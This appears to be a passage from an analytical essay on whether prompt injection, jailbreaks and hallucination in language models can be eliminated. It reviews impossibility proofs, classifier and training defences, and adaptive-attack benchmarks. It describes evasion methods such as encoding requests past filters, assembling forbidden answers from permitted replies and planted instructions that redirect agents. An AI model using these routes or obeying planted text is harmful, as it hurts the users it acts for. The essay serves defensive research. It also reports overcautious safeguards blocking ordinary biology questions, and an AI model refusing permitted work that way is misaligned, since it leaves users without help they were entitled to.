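Another problem is that the cases are all well-documented failures with clear stories. An obscure class that faded for no obvious reason would not have made the list. Broader figures are less encouraging than the table. The NCSC cites estimates of 0.5 defects per thousand lines of code in 1986 and about 1 in 2019, so developers have removed particular classes of defect without making software less faulty overall. According to Help Net Security, CISA finds that three of today's ten most common types of flaw would already have counted as unforgivable under a standard set in 2007. That standard was set before anyone knew how things would turn out, so the comparison is fairer evidence of how slowly fixes spread, though it is little evidence of whether a fix can exist.

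Several features also occur together, so the table can't show how much each one contributes. Three of the four cases without a checkable rule also lose some useful function when engineers try to fix them, possibly because a defence that can't identify the bad cases exactly will block some good ones. The only case without an opponent, malformed output, also has a single owner and a small installed base.

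Even with perfect coding, the sample would be small. Suppose a new failure resembles the five that persisted, and let r be the true share of such failures that engineers eventually remove. The chance of seeing no removals among five is (1 − r)⁵. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of r that the record doesn't rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

So the true removal rate could still be as high as about 45 per cent. Similarly, seven successes out of seven are consistent with a true rate as low as 0.05^(1/7), or about 65 per cent.

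Both calculations treat the cases as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Spam and payment fraud both work by deceiving people, and if they count as one case, the upper limit rises from 45 to 53 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would take 29 independent failures, none of them removed, which is more than twice as many as the whole table contains. The failures have also had different amounts of time to be fixed. Researchers announced Spectre only in 2018, while telephone companies took decades to end tone fraud.

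## Arguments and proofs that some failures cannot be eliminated

A mathematical proof can show that a failure is permanent, which twelve past cases can't, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Several well-known proofs about language models make assumptions that real products may not meet.

### The confusable deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that a computer company's customers could run. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for some of the compiler's output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

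Security engineers now use Hardy's term, "confused deputy", for any privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its privileges. They can usually fix the problem, for instance by having the compiler open a customer's file with only the customer's permissions. David C of the NCSC argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", for which no such fix exists. A parameterised query keeps commands separate from values, but a model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can mark which passages are data or train the model to prioritise their instructions, but the underlying system doesn't enforce the distinction. David C therefore advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do.

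His argument concerns current models and doesn't prove anything about all possible ones. Computer memory also holds programs and data as the same kind of bits, but hardware designers later added ways to stop a processor from running data as code. David C mentions one of these, a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose. Perhaps someone could add a similar tag to a language model.

It is less clear what the tag should prevent. A processor can display a photograph without running it as code, but a model can't summarise a letter without letting the letter affect its output. If the letter asks for a reply by Friday, a good summary includes that request, and a good assistant might add the deadline to the calendar. A user may also tell the assistant to do whatever their manager's latest email asks. Whether the model should act on a sentence therefore depends on what the user wants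 as well as where the sentence came from.

### Building a boundary into the model

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the word a different embedding when it appears in data, such as the email. The method groups the embedding's numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application chooses which tokens to rotate based on their source, so an attacker can't prevent the rotation by typing a fake tag.

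Zverev and colleagues modified six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They tested whether each model would follow an unrelated instruction placed among its real instructions but ignore the same instruction placed in the data. The modified models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the same models trained with ordinary tags, and remained about as useful.

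The modified models also resisted prompt injection better. On one set of attacks planted in text, the share of test cases in which the attack worked fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on average. On a harder set it fell only from 45 to 36 per cent. Both sets were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the rotation would probably succeed more often.

The rotation gives each token a label that an attacker can't forge, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the token according to that label. A database never runs a parameter as a command, whereas the modified model has only learned from examples to treat rotated tokens differently. The application must also know in advance which text is data, which is easy for an email program but harder for a chatbot whose users paste a letter and a question into the same box. So a model can represent the boundary that David C says is missing, but nobody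 has yet made a model enforce it.

### Jailbreaks and rare behaviour

Training can make a model much less likely to give forbidden help. But Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if any fixed share of bad behaviour remains, there are prompts that will bring it out, with a probability that approaches certainty as the prompts get longer.

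They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Before anyone enters a prompt, α is the weight of the badly behaved source, P₋, relative to the well-behaved source, P₊. Training reduces α, but a prompt can raise the weight of P₋ again. Similarly, if one book in a million in a library is a crime novel, someone who opens a book at random shouldn't expect a murder. But after reading a page about a detective and a body, they should expect the book to be a crime novel.

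Suppose each sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad source, and multiplies the odds in its favour by e^β on average. After n sentences the odds are

α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

so the two sources are equally likely when n = ln((1 − α)/α) / β. If α is one in a million and β is 1, this takes about 14 sentences. If better training reduces α to one in a billion, it takes about 21. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only seven more sentences.

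Wolf and colleagues also proved that standing instructions from the developer lengthen the prompt an attacker needs by only a finite amount, and that having the model write several replies and choosing the best one is not a guaranteed defence either. In experiments on Llama models, they found preliminary signs that training on human feedback made bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good, which would increase β and shorten the prompts attackers need.

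Anyone can split a model's output into better and worse parts, so treating it as a mixture assumes little. The stronger assumption is that the bad part has a fixed weight and keeps behaving badly and distinctively however long the text gets. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence 1 per cent of the time regardless of what came before. The chance that a hundred-sentence text is bad throughout is then 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the chance is even smaller for longer texts. Such a model has no part with a fixed weight that always behaves badly, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

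Real models tend to continue in the style of the text so far, which makes the theorem relevant to them, but developers can train them to return to refusing. The theorem doesn't cover separate filters that block a prompt or a reply. It shows a weakness in relying on training alone. The severity of that weakness depends on α and β, which nobody has measured for the leading closed models.

### Judging output by its meaning

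A developer who can't rely on a model to refuse can check its replies before the user receives them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no check based on meaning can always be right. Their main argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

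Suppose a model writes programs for users, and a filter must block any program that would delete the user's files. If a perfect filter existed, one could take any program Q that doesn't touch files and write a new program that does two things:

```
run Q
delete the user's files
```

The new program deletes the files only if Q eventually finishes, so the filter's result would show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q.

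Two other arguments in the paper don't depend on programs. A user could get the model to write its reply in a code that the user can read but the filter can't. A user could also assemble a forbidden result from permitted replies. For example, a pupil whose homework tutor refuses to solve an equation can ask separately about each rule needed to solve it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control what information each user can obtain.

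Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A developer who can accept some false alarms can block every program that the filter fails to verify. Most homework tutors could even block all programs without losing much of value. Because real replies have a maximum length, a complete table of correct verdicts also exists in principle, although nobody could compile it.

The argument about assembling permitted replies is more troubling in practice because it doesn't depend on rare or contrived cases. If no single reply breaks a rule, even a perfect filter that checks one reply at a time will let them all through. A better filter would have to check everything the user had asked, and it still couldn't account for what the user had learned elsewhere.

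### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Running a second large model on every request is expensive, so a company may prefer a smaller, faster filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no such filter can work. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter's designers can try out prompts on the model but can't see inside it.

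The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even on many processors at once. A harmful request can be locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Without solving it, the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from the random variation among innocent prompts, so a stricter filter would block innocent prompts too.

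Ball and colleagues also consider a model that cooperates with an attacker by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails if it can't break the cryptography. Another of their theorems, on output filters, describes replies whose harm would take far more computation to detect than any practical filter could do.

All these results show that such models exist, but not that any commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived at first. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that once seemed purely theoretical, but that a thief used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

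The proof also does not rule out two kinds of defence. Developers can look inside their own models, so a filter could check a model's internal calculations as well as its prompts. They could also use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues question the point of this, since a company with such a capable and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. But a model trained only to classify requests may be easier to trust than one trained to answer them, and the company would still need a model that answers requests.

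### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The theorems about filters depend on certain computing problems being hard, and during 2026 AI systems overturned several beliefs about which problems are. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true. It held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an article by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the new method's time grows roughly as

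2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

This grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but still faster than any polynomial (any fixed power of n). Cryptographers generally need only the weaker condition that nobody can break their systems in polynomial time. Fortnow also points out that the method doesn't speed up every problem of this type. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, explains that public-key encryption depends on narrower questions, such as how hard it is to factor large numbers.

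In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption standards rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which the algorithm exploits. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these structured problems are no longer considered hard for quantum computers, though the general versions apparently still are. The algorithm is far from practical because, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, it helps only with lattices much larger than those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers. Some of Anthropic's other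 findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the affected systems, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring.

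Ball and colleagues built their main proof on a time-lock puzzle that uses the same kind of number as RSA, the product of two large primes. Anyone who could factor the number quickly could skip the puzzle's slow computation. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report one weak sign that RSA hasn't been broken: US government guidance from 2 December still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch.

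If RSA failed, the result about fast filters might still hold. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles on a version of a lattice problem called learning with errors, and Ball and colleagues discuss extending their proof to these puzzles. The version of the result that uses a shared secret key assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. None of the 2026 results threatens these functions in general. This version needs no such assumption to hide a single harmful prompt, because a message combined with a random key of the same length, used only once, reveals nothing to someone without the key.

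To help a filter, a new attack would also have to use little enough compute to run on every prompt. The assumptions are less secure than they were in 2025, but the bigger doubt about these theorems is still whether any real model resembles the ones in the proofs.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated language models have to invent facts at a predictable rate. Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, but 2,000 of the statements are the only mention of that person's birthday.

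We can use these figures to estimate how often a new statement of this kind would give a birthday missing from the training text. If we remove one of the 10,000 statements at random, the chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday is 2,000 in 10,000, or 20 per cent. A new statement drawn from the same sources should therefore give an unfamiliar birthday about 20 per cent of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during the Second World War.

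A calibrated model, in this setting, is one whose probabilities match how often different statements really occur. If a fifth of real birthday statements are unfamiliar, then about a fifth of the model's should be too. But the model has no way of knowing a new person's birthday. If it picks one of 365 dates at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 19.9 per cent of all its birthday statements will be false. In general,

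hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − a small allowance for chance

The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern in the training text helps to predict an unfamiliar one, and that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that tend to appear repeatedly in the training text, such as the titles of well-known books. Kalai and Vempala suggest that different designs or training might remove those errors.

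A model can also avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. A model that stated only birthdays from its training text would make no such errors if that text was correct. Its output would be less varied than real writing, but most users wouldn't mind. The first stage of training pushes a model towards calibration by rewarding it for matching the distribution of text, but developers can change the model's calibration in later stages.

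### Questions designed to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one, and prove that no computable model can avoid it on every possible set of questions. They use diagonalisation, as Turing did to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

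First they put all the models in a numbered list and do the same with all the questions. They then choose the "correct" answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of every model up to that number. The table shows the first three steps with invented answers:

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | "Correct" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5, to differ from model 1 |
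| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 3, to differ from models 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0, to differ from all three |

Model 2 is wrong on question 2 and every later question. In the same way, each model is wrong on the question with its own number and every later one, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it defines the "correct" answers so that they contradict the models' answers, whereas a fact such as a person's birthday doesn't depend on what a model says. The proof therefore doesn't estimate how often models are wrong about the questions people actually ask, and a model could answer any finite list of questions correctly by looking up the answers.

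The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. If a hallucination is instead a false statement presented as fact, a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would be useless. The theorem is therefore about failing to know everything, not about making things up.

### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

In a 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to how developers grade models. They also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise responds "I don't know". They conclude that errors are unavoidable only for models that closely fit the distribution of language and don't abstain.

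For such models they proved a bound that covers more than arbitrary facts. Apart from some correction terms, which are usually small,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate in judging whether statements are valid

The judging test uses an equal mix of valid statements and errors. The proof uses the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model rarely produced errors, this judge would rarely be wrong. So if no judge could tell true birthdays from false ones using the training text, a model that fits that text will produce false ones.

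To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, set this expression to zero at p = t:

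t − k(1 − t) = 0, so k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70 per cent chance, it loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. Guessing a stranger's birthday loses about 2.99 points on average.

The penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but doesn't help it identify those cases. A model that is 90 per cent confident, but right only 60 per cent of the time, will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Even if its confidence is accurate, a model answering at a threshold of 0.75 could get up to a quarter of its answers wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 makes the penalty 99 points and limits such a model's errors to 1 per cent of its answers, but it will also withhold many answers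 that would have been right. Developers can therefore make hallucinations rarer by accepting more abstention, though how much users will tolerate probably depends on the task. A doctor checking a dose may prefer no answer to a doubtful one, but someone looking for cat names won't.

### How type systems got around Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it is free of SQL injection flaws, and the same is true of harmful replies. Google got around this limit for SQL injection with a query type that rejects some harmless queries along with the dangerous ones.

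Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A developer needs only a checker that rejects every unsafe program and still accepts enough useful ones. Google's rule for queries meets both conditions.

Some uses of language models allow the same approach. Suppose a model sorts email into five folders, and constrained decoding forces it to output one of the five names. A planted instruction can still get an email into the wrong folder, but it can't make the system delete or forward anything. A railway company could similarly have a model choose from 200 staff-approved replies. The model couldn't invent a refund policy, and no jailbreak could get a dangerous recipe out of it, but it might still choose the wrong reply.

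Checks can also remove part of a failure. A legal research tool could display a quotation only after an ordinary program finds the same words in the cited judgment. That would end invented quotations, but the model could still choose a misleading passage or misstate what it means. A proof checker can do more in mathematics because it verifies the whole argument, though somebody must still state the theorem correctly.

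A general assistant is much harder to restrict in this way. People want it to write essays, give advice and deal with email from strangers, and no known checker can verify that an essay is true or that advice is harmless. If a developer blocked everything that a program couldn't verify, the assistant could do very little. But the developer can still restrict particular actions. A travel assistant could discuss destinations freely, and possibly make errors, but be unable to buy any ticket that the user hadn't selected on a separate screen.

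## Experiments on training and filtering models to resist attack

Developers of general assistants mostly rely on two imperfect defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in what it reads. They also use classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that block user prompts or main-model replies they score as dangerous.

Both defences learn from examples, so only testing can show how well they work, and the result depends heavily on the attacks used. A fixed test uses attacks written earlier, often against other models. In an adaptive test, the attacker often knows how the defence works and, like a real attacker, can revise the attack after each response from the defended model.

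*aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for resisting both kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |

The fixed attacks barely separate the first three models and put Grok 4.1 slightly ahead of GPT-5. The adaptive attack shows large differences, but it is a general-purpose method from 2023, so a high score against it is only modest evidence of strength. The attack's age may partly explain why two Qwen3.5 models that anyone can download scored 98 and 99, above every commercial model in the test.

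### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90 per cent of test cases against most of the defences.

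Some of these tests used AgentDojo, a test bed that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024 and that many later studies have adopted. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. An agent (a model that can use tools such as email or bank transfers) receives one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. The test software plants an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to a stranger, in something the agent will read. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's instruction.

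In such tests, researchers usually report how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent still finishes the user's task under attack, and how often it finishes when there is no attack. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence would resist most attacks but often fail to finish the task during one.

Two of the 12 defences only change the prompt. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

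A third defence used an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, but one automated method beat it in 96 per cent of cases and another in 98 per cent. The team found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these prompting defences. The defences had apparently blocked particular known attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, as many defences against adversarial images had done.

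The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Its results therefore don't show how much the attacks would cost a criminal. It also used each defence's own tests where it could, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

### Training agents on attacks

Developers can also train an agent on attacks that have already worked. An automated tool attacks the agent thousands of times, and the developer uses the successful attacks in further training that rewards the agent for ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the user's task. Intuitively, a tool that finds more successful attacks should produce a better-defended agent.

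He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested this with two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith is a strong attacker. In its designers' tests, described in *PISmith* (2026), it reached a success rate of 95 per cent against GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model on which every fixed attack failed. He and colleagues ran both tools against the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successes and tried three new attacks on both copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, gives the results as plain counts:

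| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which attacks worked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining (worst of three attacks) | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The test was small, and a gap this wide would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if the two copies were equally robust. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard, because the team chose ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model.

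He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Each tool earns the same reward for a successful attack whether the trick is new or old, so it tends to reuse whatever works. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these depend on differences in wording, and a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about other attacks.

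PIPETTE, the team's own method, sorts successful attacks by strategy and gives the tool an extra reward for any attack that known strategies don't explain. It also changes the retraining by giving feedback on individual tokens, which discourages words and actions that obey the planted instruction and encourages those the user's task needs. A single score for a whole task doesn't identify the step that went wrong, and an agent trained on such scores can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

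After retraining, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times hijacked between 0 and 10 per cent of the 40 hard tasks, depending on which of three models they faced. Even zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Retraining didn't make the agents too cautious to complete ordinary tasks. With no attack under way, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95 per cent of its tasks after retraining, compared with 61.86 per cent before.

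This residual rate is the best the team could measure with the attacks it used, and a better attack could raise it. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows how much difference that can make. It gave several adaptive attacks on AI agents the same number of tries against the same defences, including a new attack that builds on older ones:

| Defence | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
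| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

DataFilter tries to remove planted instructions from the material the agent reads. Progent limits which actions the agent may take, so a deceived agent can do less harm. Against the earlier attacks, DataFilter looked almost as good as Progent. Against the new one, DataFilter let through more than four times as many attacks as Progent and did worse than PIGuard, a detector. The share of attacks that got past Progent also rose, but much less.

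Agents that operate a web browser seem to be worse protected. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agent type and defence on imitation web pages. The attacker could revise each page up to ten times, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed a harmful final step, such as downloading a file. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average, and pages that worked on one agent also worked on others unchanged.

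### Classifiers around the model

A classifier has an easier job than the model it protects because it only has to recognise dangerous exchanges. In January 2025 Anthropic described constitutional classifiers, which are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers use the rules to generate many artificial examples, then train one classifier on these to screen prompts and another to screen replies. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

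Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The 86 per cent is for a model that already had safety training, so in this test the classifiers stopped far more jailbreaks than the training did. They also increased the computation needed by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse a further 0.38 per cent of harmless queries. In a public contest with prizes for breaking the system, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

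The first version judged prompts and replies separately, but a reply can look harmless without its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the prompt and reply together. This worked better but took 50 per cent more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the combined classifier. A false alarm at the first stage doesn't bother the user, because it only leads to a second check.

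In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reads the model's own internal calculations. At each token it estimates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is a list of numbers from inside the model, w is a list of weights learned from labelled conversations, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages over neighbouring tokens, so that a single alarming word doesn't set it off. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also has access to the model's internal state, which Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof assumes a filter lacks.

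The team paid outsiders to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 tries | 0.073% |
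| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model. Anthropic also reports 87 per cent fewer wrongful refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38 per cent rate in the original paper. Refusals fell by only about a third relative to the version of the old design in this table, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

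The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. At the oldest system's breach rate, testers would have found about 3.7 breaches in 198,000 tries on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and prizes over time.

Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none that fully defeated the earlier two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

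Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent, but it scored 49 per cent under one jailbreaking method and 32.3 per cent under another. The team found the gap between the two methods worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

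Academic researchers have reported a detector that holds up fairly well under adaptive attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, showed that attackers who knew how earlier detectors worked could cut those detectors' success rates to nearly zero. Their own detector, which follows a prompt's progress through the model's layers, still caught 85 per cent of attacks designed to evade it, but on a small, old model and at a setting that also flags about 5 per cent of harmless prompts. That is too many false alarms for a company that answers millions of questions a day. The researchers also ran the adaptive attack themselves, and several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed their own designers' tests.

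### Hours and dollars

Success rates are hard to compare between studies because each uses different attacks. Some testers instead measure how much work a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models.

The same model can be well protected in one area and badly in another. Jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gains in protection to companies' effort and investment in guarding against a narrow set of dangers. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

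FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost in dollars. In July 2026, the team tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts had built from the same components. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

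| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to break in cyber alone. Grok 4.3, its predecessor, had ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. This fits Davies's view that safeguards improve where a company works on them.

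The figures for the two weak models are convincing because the testers found the jailbreaks. The figures for the strong ones are harder to interpret. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out any method that revises an attack in response to the model's answers, so this was a fixed test of the kind that many weak defences have passed. If the 1,000 random jailbreaks were representative, finding no universal ones among them implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all possible combinations are universal. But the components can form more than 100 million combinations, so there could still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably spend using this toolkit, and someone with a better method might spend less.

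### Later results against the models that held

In August 2026, AI Frontiers mentioned a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. That jailbreak is the clearest sign that the leaderboard had missed something. Claude Fable 5's record is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as breaking the model.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards soon after its release on 9 June 2026. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, though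 it considered full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. Around the same time, an independent hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed this (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

These disputes arise partly because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may therefore obtain only fairly safe material. Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many kinds of task they unlock, and how easy they are to use and to find. This is sensible, but it makes a developer's claims harder to compare over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a weaker claim than having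 found no jailbreaks at all.

The margin also makes the model less useful. At launch, Fable 5 handed even the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that case. But in a later article on its biology safeguards, it acknowledged that Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and so wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch.

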